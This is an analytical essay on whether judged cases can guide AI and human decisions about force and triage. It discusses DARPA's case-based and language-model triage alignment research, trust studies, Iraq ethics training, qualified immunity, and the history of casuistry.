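A principle such as fairness gives a model little guidance, because the model fills in its meaning from its training text. Cases are more specific, but they raise the problem of relevance again. In Caputo's view, case-based alignment has no way to determine which similarities matter except by asking experts. The experts may overlook things that other people would notice, and the public gets no chance to discuss the experts' choices.

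A model might work out which dimensions matter from where people change their verdicts. If people approve an answer for a company whose players are all 18 or over, but reject the same answer when the players are 17, the model can learn that adulthood matters. Caputo doubts that this would work in general, because a model might need examples of nearly every possible situation. He proposes that the public choose some principles and that a language model write borderline cases for each. People would then judge the cases, explain their judgments and argue about which similarities should count.

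When Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, nobody had used the case-based method to train a language model. He has since begun working with the team that devised the method. His proposal would give some say to people who might be in a car at a checkpoint, which armies seldom do. But most of these people would not know what a soldier sees at a checkpoint at night, so officers would still have to contribute.

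### Which differences matter?

Lawyers who study trade secrets already have a list of 26 factors, such as whether a company took any measures to protect its information. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for signs of these factors inside three small language models. (Li Zhang is not the Zhang who tested moderation, and Ashley co-designed Truth-Teller.) They gave the models thousands of short passages, most of which expressed one of the factors. In one, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive that anyone in the firm can open. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a passage expressed a given factor.

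The classifier scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But another classifier, which used only the words and pairs of words in each passage, was nearly perfect too. The models therefore contain information about the factors, but the experiment can't show whether they represent the legal idea or only the wording that usually goes with it. Another language model had written the passages specifically to express the factors. A sentry's report could be a harder test, because it might describe a driver who ignored a warning without using the words "ignored" or "warning".

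*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests what models do when they already have the factors. Suppose soldiers in an earlier case warned a driver with a flare, and soldiers in the new case used a loudspeaker instead. The missing flare matters less because both drivers were warned. The researchers call a difference significant only if nothing else in the weaker case serves the same purpose.

The researchers gave six models 253 pairs of invented trade-secret cases for each task, with four factors in each case. For the harder tasks, they added a chart showing how each factor supports broader legal issues. Every model listed the differences between the cases perfectly. The next task was to say whether a particular difference could be played up or played down. The five models that reason at length before answering scored between 65 and 92 per cent on this task, but only between 11 and 34 per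 cent when they had to find all the significant differences. The sixth model, which answers without reasoning at length first, got none right on that last task.

The marking was strict, because one missing or extra item made the whole answer wrong. Some of the mistakes look careless. For example, one model classified a difference as significant because it had missed another fact in the precedent that supported the same issue. The scores are also probably out of date, because the models are from 2025 and language models have improved a great deal since then.

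The researchers marked the answers against those of a conventional program, which applied fixed rules to the chart. Anyone with such a chart can therefore find the significant differences without a language model. The difficult part is judging what supports what, and researchers did that in the 1990s when they drew the chart using legal experts' knowledge of past cases. No finished chart would exist for a new kind of case, such as the first ambulance to arrive at a checkpoint.

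### Scenarios that someone has tidied

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Almost all used questions or scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features. By the review's count, only one paper gave a model a raw stream of information and left it to find what mattered. Fifty-two papers compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only three tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

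Some of the same researchers (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describe in *Discerning What Matters* how writers pick out the relevant features, often without noticing. Writers drop details that don't matter, use words like "steal" and "lie" that contain a judgment, and usually end with a question that shows the reader there is a dilemma. Readers also expect a short story to mention things for a reason, so a driver's headscarf would seem important simply because it was mentioned.

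Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this helps. In the first, six models and some members of the public answered five questions about 12 scenarios from earlier research. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing their source. Four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five questions. GPT-4o did best at identifying features, where its answers would win about 58 of every 100 comparisons with a human answer.

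For the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new scenarios, removing the loaded language and mixing the relevant features in with irrelevant details. Three of the models did significantly worse than the members of the public at finding those features, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. Its answers would have won about 53 comparisons in 100 in the first experiment, but about 41 in the second. The models were still as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

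The researchers call this a striking reversal, though the differences are modest. They also can't be sure that irrelevant detail caused it, because the first set of scenarios had been published and the models may have been trained on them, while the second set was new. The researchers chose each human answer as the best of several, which set a higher standard than the average person would. All six models are also old. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust any test that uses only tidy scenarios, because a model that does well on those may do worse when it has to find the relevant facts itself.

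Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the judges did not rate their answers significantly higher than those of the general public on any question. The judges were laypeople, who may not have recognised expertise. But the practice view predicts that people who have made many such decisions would do especially well, not that philosophers would, and the experiment had no such group.

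Gemini 1.5 Flash was one of the three models that missed relevant features in the second experiment, but it was better than people at naming further information that might matter. An army might find this ability more useful than a search for precedents. A program that generated questions on the night of a shooting, such as whether the driver could read the stop sign, could improve the record while witnesses were still available to answer them.

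## What happened when battlefield medical decisions were modelled on past cases?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested software that decides which casualties to treat first in the way a particular person would. One of the systems works from a library of past decisions. The research programme, called In the Moment, does not cover decisions about whom to kill.

Modelling triage, the sorting of patients by priority, can show only a limited amount about lethal force. A medic choosing between two casualties wants both to live and needs no special justification for helping either, whereas a soldier needs one before he may fire at all. Two good medics might also rank the same patients differently, but if one officer would fire at an ambulance at a checkpoint and another would not, one of them is making a terrible mistake. Triage still resembles the checkpoint decision in that people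 have to choose quickly on poor information, and someone may die because of their choice.

### Experts who disagree

Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with correct ones. DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from the premise that this is impossible for the hardest battlefield decisions, because trusted experts disagree about them and no single answer is right. In *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, describes an alternative he took from medical imaging. Radiologists often outline the same organ slightly differently, so researchers collect many experts' outlines and check whether a computer's outline falls within their range. DARPA planned to collect trusted people's decisions in the same way and see where an AI system's decisions fell among them.

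The comparison with radiologists is less reassuring than it sounds, because they disagree about where a real edge lies on a scan, whereas medics may disagree about what matters. A decision can also be wrong even if it falls within the range of respected opinion, which in 1650 included the view that it was permissible to kill a man over a slap.

The researchers describe how experts differ by measuring attributes, which are tendencies that show up across many decisions. Merit focus is the tendency to favour patients who were not to blame for what happened, and affiliation focus is the tendency to favour patients from one's own unit. Other attributes include how far a medic tries to save the most people, how much weight he gives to survivors' expected quality of life, and whether he looks for more casualties or stays with the ones he has.

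Two teams built the decision-making programs. Parallax Advanced Research, working with Drexel University and Knexus Research, used case-based reasoning, and the software company Kitware used language models. Other contractors measured people's attributes and ran the tests. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek predicted that triage would need methods that did not rely mainly on training data, because methods that do can be "notoriously brittle".

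### From stored decisions to a choice

One of Kitware's scenarios illustrates both systems. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the medic must choose which person to treat first.

The case-based program prepares for such choices by building a library of past scenarios in which somebody's decision is known. For each scenario, it lists and analyses the possible decisions, then stores the scenario, the person's decision, the analysis and a score for the attribute that the person's decision expressed. It then learns how much weight to give each feature when it checks whether two cases are similar.

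In *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, Rauch, Addison and colleagues describe three tools for analysing decisions. The first is a simulation that plays out a decision many times, filling in unknown facts differently each time, to see which outcomes are likely and how good they are. The second is a set of rules of thumb like those people use when they have no time to consider everything. The third is a memory of earlier episodes, from which the program estimates the probability of things the medic can't observe, which might include internal bleeding in a quiet patient.

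When given a new scenario, the program again lists and analyses the possible decisions. For each decision *d*, it finds the most similar past cases and takes a weighted average of their attribute scores. This average, *s*(*d*), estimates the score of a person who would make that decision. The program then chooses the decision whose *s*(*d*) is closest to *t*, the score of the person it is imitating.

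Suppose the program is imitating a medic whose merit focus is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The past decisions most like treating the thief first have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2 if they count equally. Those most like treating the other person first have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.8. Since 0.8 is closer to 0.7, the program chooses to treat the other person first. If the medic's merit focus were 0.3, the program would use the same past decisions but choose to treat the thief first.

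The program also has to justify its choice by giving the situation, the factors for and against the decision, and the weight of each factor in that situation. Rauch and colleagues argue that a neural network can't give such a justification, because it doesn't decide in a human way and somebody has to explain its decisions afterwards. A medic could learn something from the program's list, but the list would be incomplete if it left out that the program put the thief second because it was imitating someone who cares about blame.

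Casuists and courts do not use cases this way. The library records what people chose and what sort of person would choose it, but not whether they were right. The program could use a careless medic's decisions to imitate that medic, just as it could use an excellent medic's.

People also supplied much of the judgment about relevance, as they did for earlier case-based ethics programs. Molineaux, Weber and colleagues published the first experiments in 2024, in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*. They used datasets created by scientists at two other contractors, BBN and Soar Technology, and those scientists' methods for detecting people's attributes from their decisions.

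In the simulated military triage experiments, the program got better at making the choices expected of a person with a given profile, which several of the same researchers later summarised as improved alignment. Improved alignment doesn't mean that more of the simulated patients survived, or that experienced medics thought the choices were good.

### Cases against descriptions

Kitware's system can work from a description of the person instead of a library of past cases. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists, who also labelled the answers, for example as high or low in fairness. The researchers told a model to act like someone with, say, high fairness and asked it the same question five times. They then asked five more times with the opposite description and subtracted those answers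 from the total. The best model, a small version of Llama 2, matched the labels for high scores 83 per cent of the time and those for low scores 86 per cent of the time, up from about half without any description. The labels were meant to be obvious, so the test mainly showed that the model could play a character when told to.

In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the scenario with the thief. With no description of what to value, the model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were worse. When they instructed it to give weight to moral desert, it chose the other person, and its output gave that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

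In later versions, a language model scores each option on the relevant attributes, and simple arithmetic picks the option closest to the target. Adams and Basharat (2025), of Kitware, say that earlier methods lacked fine control and suffered from the models' own biases. The final step is now much like that of the case-based program, but the scores come from a language model instead of similar past cases.

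*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly outside medicine. A case-based program, GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose insurance plans for three imaginary people. Alex avoids all risk, Chad welcomes it and Brie is in between. The case-based program learned from 5,000 examples, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 received only descriptions of the three people. Each system answered the same 1,000 questions on behalf of each person. The case-based program and GPT-4 were both right 89.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 was right 89.5 per cent of the time, a difference of about nine answers out of 3,000.

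The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but did worse for Brie, a difference the overall scores don't show. The case-based program did better than the language models for Brie. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing phrases that also fit the extremes. A case-based program can aim for 0.5, or for 0.6 if someone wants Brie to take slightly more risk. This modestly supports the storage view, since a collection of decisions may preserve a degree of caution that an expert would struggle to put into words.

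But the correct answers came from a neural network that the researchers used to score how much tolerance of risk each option implied, not from choices made by real people like Brie. That may have helped the case-based program, which worked from numbers while the language models read text. The team included several people who had built the case-based program, and both language models are now well out of date. The comparison is also weak evidence about triage, because someone who picks the wrong insurance plan loses money, and the questions did not require anyone to weigh one person's life against another's.

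### Would medics hand over the decision?

DARPA measures success mainly by trust, which *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to a program. The idea is that people will delegate more readily to a program that shares their attributes.

The early evidence was mixed. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, measured two attributes, concern for the number of survivors and concern for their quality of life. They then showed people decisions made by programs, which were presented only as anonymous decision-makers. In a trial with 32 medics, nurses, paramedics and emergency doctors, a closer match between participant and program did not significantly predict more trust. The researchers thought that the scenarios had been unclear and that they had asked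 too few questions, about 12 per attribute, when an accurate profile might take 30 to 50.

In the next study, the researchers added a score for how badly each patient was hurt and cut the scenarios to six questions. This time a closer match predicted trust and delegation, but only for the number of survivors. They then rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group, and found the relationship for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but trying a second way of scoring after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so they would need to repeat the study with new people.

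Cohn and colleagues used decisions from both the case-based and the language-model systems but did not report separate results for each, so their findings can't show whether people trusted the case-based system.

The best-known result concerns only the language models. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a study of 64 military medical staff. They came from a group, mostly combat medics, recruited at an Air National Guard unit in Virginia and an army division in Hawaii. The researchers measured participants' merit focus, affiliation focus, concern for their own safety, and preference for searching or staying. They then showed participants decisions by programs that matched them closely, programs that matched them poorly, and a baseline program with no target to match. Asked to choose between the matching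 program and the baseline, participants chose the matching one 85 per cent of the time.

This is a large preference, and it equals the target that DARPA had set for the programme's second phase. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes that target as the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, but the experiment measured which of two programs participants preferred. A medic who would have delegated to neither still had to pick one. Trust ratings, which did not force a choice, were only weakly correlated with how well a program matched the participant. The correlation was about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

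The attributes seem to be more than a product of the questionnaire, because people's scores predicted some of what they did in a virtual-reality version of the task, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This supports the programme's assumption that medics have fairly stable ways of deciding.

Britain ran its own trial in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, medics first made decisions at a desk and then in virtual reality. They later reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose attributes did or did not match their own, and said whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The announcement gave no results, and UK Defence Journal reported in *AI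 tested to support battlefield medical decisions* that the analysis was still under way.

### Does trust show that a decision is right?

Medics may trust a program partly because it agrees with them, which would make their trust weaker evidence that its triage is sound. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training, then showed them a supposed decision-maker's choices in similar scenarios. When the decision-maker had chosen as they had, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. The participants could not judge whether the choices were medically sound, and seem to have trusted the decision-maker partly because it agreed with them.

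Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped. People who saw no explanation gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference could have been due to chance. This is only weak evidence that a case-based program's justifications will persuade people, although the participants were not medics and the explanations did not come from that program.

The programme's defenders can reply that likeness is the right standard when no answer is correct. A doctor who leaves a ward for the night would understandably prefer to hand it to a colleague who shares her priorities. If she is responsible for what happens while she is away, she has some claim to have things done her way. This argument is reasonable where the remaining options are equally defensible, but the patients have not agreed to let one doctor's opinions about blame decide the order in which they are treated.

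The law also does not permit some of the measured differences. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A medic who treats lightly wounded men from his own unit before a badly wounded prisoner breaks that rule, however experienced he is. A program that copied his decisions would recommend the same violation, and he would probably trust the program.

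Cohn and colleagues recognise this danger. A program modelled on someone who cares a great deal about quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities a lower priority, and they recommend that personal profiles never override official medical doctrine. They also suggest applying the method to rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force. The danger would be greater there. A program modelled on a sentry who fires early would advise him to fire early, and the evidence from triage suggests he would be inclined to trust that advice, though its agreement with his own judgment would do nothing to protect the ambulance driver.

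A program that closely imitates an outstanding medic should usually decide well. But people need to know that the medic is outstanding before they choose to copy her, and a high alignment score doesn't show that she is.

### Rules and justified exceptions

In *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, the case-based team (Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an AI's decisions against the rules of the profession whose work it does. The test doesn't depend on anyone's trust. It is based on the idea that an AI doing a professional's job should be at least as competent as the professional. For battlefield triage, the rules are mainly the Tactical Combat Casualty Care guidelines, which set out how to treat the wounded in combat.

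The guidelines don't cover every situation, and sometimes the treatment they recommend is impossible. Human experts then depart from the guidelines, often in ways that earlier cases support. Under the proposal, a program may also depart from them if analogous past decisions justify it.

Suppose the rules call for flying a casualty out immediately, but fog has grounded the helicopters, and the program recommends carrying him to a road. A checker that had only the rules would count this as an error. One that also had a library of past cases might find a medic who did the same thing in a sandstorm and accept the recommendation. It seems sensible to use written rules for ordinary patients and past cases for circumstances that the rules don't cover. This approach also adds a standard that the original program lacked, by which a decision can be wrong even if the person the program imitates would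 have made it.

Courts do something similar when they distinguish a precedent, but a court has to give a reason for the exception, and other judges can reject it. A medic in a sandstorm may not have recorded a reason. If the library contains only what he did, the checker can establish that someone once departed from the rules in a similar situation, but not that he was right to.

That matters most when the same departure is common. If medics under pressure had repeatedly treated their own wounded ahead of prisoners with worse injuries, the checker would find many similar decisions the next time a program recommended this. It would accept the recommendation unless someone had already marked those decisions as mistakes.

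## Do judged cases keep their value without people who practise with them?

Only people who can still recognise a mistaken decision can mark it as a mistake. A case library also needs these people to teach newcomers how to use the cases and to judge new cases as they arise. Armies, courts and churches have sometimes neglected this work, and the results give some idea of how much value the cases have by themselves.

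### Ninety minutes in Iraq

Surveys of American soldiers in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 found that fewer than half would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. About one in seven admitted to damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily. The general commanding one American division there ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, measured the results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

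The training used cases taken from war films. In a clip from *Platoon*, soldiers search a village just after a fight. In a 25-second clip from *Black Hawk Down*, someone has to decide whether a child is a combatant. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next rank down, until the whole brigade had taken part in small groups of people who served together. The leaders had a script of questions and points, and the organisers encouraged them to connect the clips with what their unit was facing. Soldiers had said earlier that slide briefings did little for them and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders and from people who had deployed before.

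The film showed the facts without a verdict, so a clip became a judged case only when a leader the soldiers knew was there to judge it.

Warner and colleagues compared two anonymous surveys. In August 2007, three or four months into a 15-month deployment, 397 soldiers from the brigade answered the first. The training took place in December and January. About three months later, 421 of 500 randomly chosen soldiers answered the same questions.

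| Soldiers who said that they | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| saw a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| met ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

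The fall in hitting and kicking could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. They are impressive for an hour and a half of teaching. But every soldier in the division took the course, so there was no untrained brigade to compare with, and something else that changed between August and the spring may explain the results.

Warner and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that soldiers simply learned to behave better as they gained experience. In the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse. Combat was also the strongest predictor of misconduct, and the second group had seen more of it than the first, so one would have expected more misconduct from the second group.

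The time periods the survey covered weaken that second reply. It counted combat since the start of the deployment, but after the training it asked about misconduct only in the latest three months. Violence in Iraq fell steeply between the summer of 2007 and the spring of 2008. The second group may therefore have had a violent autumn followed by three fairly quiet months, with fewer occasions to wreck a house or hit someone.

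Less intense fighting would not so easily explain why more soldiers said they would report a comrade. But they were predicting their own behaviour soon after their commanders had told them how they should behave. The survey also didn't ask whether anyone had wrongly killed a non-combatant, so it is only indirect evidence about decisions to use lethal force.

Warner and colleagues doubt that the choice of clips mattered much to the training's success. They credit the leaders' discussions, which made soldiers more aware of ethical problems and of what their leaders expected. Nobody tested this, since no group had only the clips or only the discussion. If they are right, the result favours the practice view. Fairly crude cases can apparently teach something when a respected leader talks them through, but the study gives no reason to think that soldiers would learn the same from the clips alone.

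It is also unclear whether the soldiers learned to judge or learned what their superiors wanted. If a sergeant had shrugged at the clip of the village, his squad might have learned from the same film that nobody minded what it showed.

A clip shown in an ethics class is also limited because everyone watching knows it contains an ethical problem. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, argue for putting ethical scenarios into demanding field exercises as well as classrooms. The first training aim they cite is that soldiers should recognise the moral aspects of a situation. A tired platoon that comes across a wounded prisoner halfway through an exercise gets some practice at this, because nobody has told them that the prisoner is the point of the lesson.

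### What police learn from the courts

American court cases are much better material than film clips because they are real and come with the judges' reasons. Qualified immunity, the rule that officers need not pay damages unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did, assumes that officers can learn from these cases. In *Qualified Immunity's Boldest Lie*, Schwartz (2021) checked whether California police are taught about them.

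She found 284 decisions in which the Supreme Court or the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had applied *Garner* or *Graham* to a particular use of force. Of these, 108 were about shootings. She then read police policies and 329 outlines for training courses that covered the law on force. More than three-quarters of the outlines mentioned none of the 284 decisions. Of the 267 outlines for serving officers, 66 mentioned at least one, but together they mentioned only 19 different decisions.

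Written policies were no better. The private company Lexipol supplies policies to about 95 per cent of California's law enforcement agencies. Its use-of-force policy takes its wording almost directly from *Graham* and gives no examples. One of Lexipol's founders told Schwartz that he had not yet seen an appeals court decision that added a new rule to *Graham*'s general reasonableness standard.

The outlines tend to leave out the facts of the few cases they include. In *Scott v. Henrich*, for example, officers shot a man after he pointed a gun at them, and the Ninth Circuit found that they had not used excessive force. A community college's outline cites the case only for the principle that officers do not necessarily have to use the least intrusive force. A recruit who knew about the gun might ask whether the principle also holds for someone who is unarmed, but the outline does not mention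 the gun. Schwartz also found no in-service outline that compared several cases to show where lawful force ends.

Judges make these comparisons when they decide whether an officer had fair warning. Schwartz describes a Sacramento deputy who used a taser on Paul Tereschenko, a large, agitated man who was tossing two deputies around. The Ninth Circuit compared this with three earlier incidents in which officers had used tasers unconstitutionally. It noted that one officer had fired darts at a man at least fifteen feet away, and that another had shocked a pregnant woman three times in less than a minute while she clutched her steering wheel. The deputy had shocked Tereschenko once, with the taser held against his body. The court decided that the earlier cases were too different to have warned the deputy, and granted him immunity. This reasoning makes sense only if a deputy in the middle of a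 struggle might have remembered cases that were more similar.

Instructors may say more in class than their outlines record. Schwartz doubts that they do, since the courses instructors themselves take contain few cases, and a police expert told her that trainers don't discuss cases even when an outline is full of them. Her documents come only from California, but the experts she consulted described similar training elsewhere.

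California does make officers practise. They must complete at least 24 hours of further training every two years, half of it on what the state calls "perishable skills". That half includes four hours on firearms or on a simulator in which officers decide whether to use force. The practice cases seem to be invented. In its workbook for recruits, the state likewise gives sample situations that don't appear to come from judged cases, and tells recruits not to treat the responses described there as the only reasonable ones.

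That may be a sensible way to teach. Schwartz doesn't think officers should study every decision on force, and she sees no reason to believe they would remember the details in a fast and dangerous encounter. Her study therefore doesn't show that officers would shoot fewer people if they knew more cases. It does show that a public library of carefully reasoned cases can grow for decades without reaching most of the officers whose decisions it covers. Lawyers and judges use it every day, so it probably sharpens their judgment, but they don't have to decide on the spot whether to use force.

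### From cases to manuals

Sixteenth-century confessors studied their cases, for an hour a day if they followed Nadal's advice. By the eighteenth century, Catholic moralists had adopted a method that James Keenan calls "geometric" in *The Return of Casuistry*. The writer of a manual applied a principle to a case to get the answer, as a geometer proves a theorem from axioms, so a case could no longer change how anyone judged the next one. The method lasted until the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s.

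Keenan uses the doctrine of double effect as his example. A geometric casuist would check Frank Richards's use of bombs in the French cellars against the doctrine's four conditions and approve it, without asking whether Richards had shouted a warning first. Walzer noticed the warning because he started from the incident.

Keenan says little about why casuistry hardened, except that the manual writers had few doubts about their principles. The scandal over killing for honour probably contributed, because the Church had just condemned dozens of ingenious opinions and had good reason to prefer fixed answers. Casuistry also tends to produce rules when it goes well. Keenan expects that a religious order which judged candidates with HIV one by one for several years might eventually be able to state a rule for them. That rule would help the next committee, but Keenan also quotes the philosopher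 Martha Nussbaum, who says that a good rule summarises wise particular choices and is not the final authority. People who have never made such choices will find it hard to tell what the summary left out.

The manuals may have been a symptom of declining judgment as well as a cause. Keenan cites Jonsen and Toulmin's finding that Greeks, Romans and Jews often preferred the verdicts of prudent judges, and hurried to write detailed laws only when they lacked such judges. If the manuals were likewise written because too few confessors could judge well without them, better manuals would not have helped much.

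The older skill partly survived. When a question arose that no principle covered, writers in the manual tradition went back to comparing cases. In the late nineteenth century Aloysius Sabetti, a Neapolitan Jesuit who taught in the United States, both applied principles and compared cases. In the 1940s and 1950s, John Ford and Gerald Kelly compared cases to deal with racial integration, organ transplants and carpet bombing. Ford's article condemning the bombing of cities appeared in 1944, while the bombing was still going on.

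This is some support for the storage view, since it was still possible to reason in the old way after two centuries of manuals. But Sabetti, Ford and Kelly were professional moralists who spent their careers on cases of one kind or another, so their practice had narrowed but not stopped. Jonsen and Toulmin are a better test, because they had to work out from the books alone what *The Return of Casuistry* calls a "members-only science". Jonsen recovered his three steps that way, but he found no rule for when to go back to the original paradigm. The books don't show whether the casuists had no such rule or whether good confessors had a feeling for it that nobody wrote down.

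### Shootings without a verdict

A collection of judged cases also becomes less useful if people stop judging new ones. When an officer claims immunity, a court can ask whether he violated the Constitution and whether the law was already clear. In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court told judges to answer the constitutional question first. A family that sued might still get no money, but the court would have said whether the officer acted lawfully, and other officers would learn from a ruling against him not to do the same.

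The Supreme Court dropped this requirement in *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a case that began, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, when a man in Utah sold methamphetamine to an informant and police entered his house without a warrant. The judges ruled unanimously that a court may grant immunity because the law was unclear, without deciding whether the Constitution was violated. In a shooting case, the officer can therefore win without the court deciding whether he should have fired.

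Leong, in *Guest Commentary*, lists respectable reasons for the change: the waste of time and money on questions that don't affect the result, the principle that courts should avoid unnecessary constitutional rulings, and the risk of bad decisions when judges have to rule early in a case with too little evidence and argument. The last reason matters for any case library, because a hasty verdict based on too little evidence could mislead officers for years, and having no verdict may be better.

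But a missing verdict can do harm too. Suppose an officer fires at a driver in circumstances no court has considered. A judge grants him immunity because no precedent forbids what he did, without deciding whether the shooting was lawful. When another officer does the same thing a year later, there is still no precedent, so he gets immunity too. Schwartz quotes a federal judge, Don Willett, who summed this up as "Heads defendants win, tails plaintiffs lose." In theory, the cycle could go on forever.

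In *The New Qualified Immunity* (2015), Nielson and Walker examined more than 800 appeals court decisions to see how often judges now leave the constitutional question undecided. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend recent work, courts did so in about one case in four after *Pearson*, compared with less than 6 per cent of cases while *Saucier* was in force. The rate had also been about one in four before *Saucier*, so *Pearson* seems to have returned courts to their earlier practice. Nielson and Walker say that courts still decide the question most of the time, and that worries about "constitutional stagnation" may contain some truth. Their figures cover immunity cases in general, so the rate for shootings could be higher or lower.

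Nielson and Walker found that courts have also become less likely to find a violation while granting immunity. These rulings are especially valuable to a case library because they warn future officers without penalising the one who had no warning. If they become rarer while judges keep ruling that other officers acted lawfully, the library will keep gaining permissions but few new prohibitions. *Pearson* may not be the cause. The Jotwell review points out that judges may instead have become less willing to recognise new rights.

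The results also depend on which judges hear the case. The Ninth Circuit found violations 16.4 per cent of the time, and the Fifth Circuit, which ruled on Ashtian Barnes's death, only 1.3 per cent. *Strategic Immunity*, Nielson's post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, describes a second study he did with Walker. Three-judge panels appointed entirely by Republican presidents were more likely to decide the constitutional question and, when they did, to find no violation. Panels appointed entirely by Democratic presidents were the most likely to recognise a new right. Mixed panels showed no significant differences. One in five decisions that recognised a new right was unpublished, so it may not count as a warning in later cases.

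Nielson and Walker recommend requiring judges to explain why they decide the constitutional question or leave it open. Readers would then at least know whether judges left it open because the evidence was poor or because they saw no need to decide it.

### Looking after a computer's cases

Computer case libraries have the opposite problem, because a program can keep adding cases after they have stopped being useful. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025) say in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* that the need for careful maintenance often limits how useful such systems are. Near-duplicates slow down the search, contradictory cases support different answers, and some cases go out of date.

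Suppose an army equips its checkpoints with barriers that can stop a speeding car. In the older cases, soldiers were right to fire because they had no other way to stop the driver. A program that matches new cases to old ones will still rate these as very similar to a new case, and will recommend firing at a car that the barrier would have stopped. Somebody has to notice that the old verdicts depended on the lack of a barrier, which the records may not mention because no checkpoint had one. Deleting old cases is also risky, since an unusual case that nobody has consulted for years may be the only one about an ambulance.

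A case-based reasoning system has other parts to maintain besides its cases. Pradeep and colleagues divide the knowledge in such a system into the cases, the vocabulary that describes them, the standards for judging similarity, and the knowledge needed to adapt an old solution to a new problem. They note that developers rarely build all four fully, because of the cost. This division helps the storage view because it shows that a system can hold judgments about relevance separately from the cases. But those judgments go out of date too. The army would have to add barriers to the vocabulary and decide how much they matter before the program could take them into account.

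### A barber, a ball game and a new law school

The best historical evidence for the storage view comes from Roman law. Roman jurists gave expert opinions on legal cases, some real and some invented. The Romans called them *prudentes*, from the Latin word for practical wisdom. In 533 the emperor Justinian published the *Digest*, fifty books of extracts from their writings, about three centuries after most of the jurists had died.

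Several of their cases concern killing. In one, a barber is shaving a slave when a ball from a nearby game hits his hand, and the razor cuts the slave's throat. The jurist Ulpian reports one colleague's view that whoever was at fault is liable, and another's that the barber was at fault. He adds that there is good reason to blame a barber who works where people usually play or many pass by. But he sees some merit in the reply that anyone who trusts himself to a barber in a dangerous place has only himself to blame.

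In another case, a man pruning a tree drops a branch and kills a passing slave. The jurist Paul holds him liable if the branch fell in a public place and he had not shouted a warning in time. Paul also reports an older opinion that the pruner can be at fault even on private land, if a careful person would have foreseen the danger or if he shouted too late for anyone to avoid the branch. A soldier could learn from this that he may still be at fault if he fires a warning flare at a car only two seconds before he shoots.

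The *Digest* therefore contains much of what a good case library needs, including reasons, changed circumstances and disagreements between experts. Yet hardly anyone in western Europe seems to have used it for nearly five hundred years after about 600. The text survived, notably in a sixth-century manuscript now in Florence. Around 1100, a teacher named Irnerius began lecturing on it in Bologna, and his successors continued. Students came from all over Europe, and Roman law became a foundation of legal education across much of the continent. They learned to argue from the cases even though no teacher in the West could have shown them how the jurists had used those cases.

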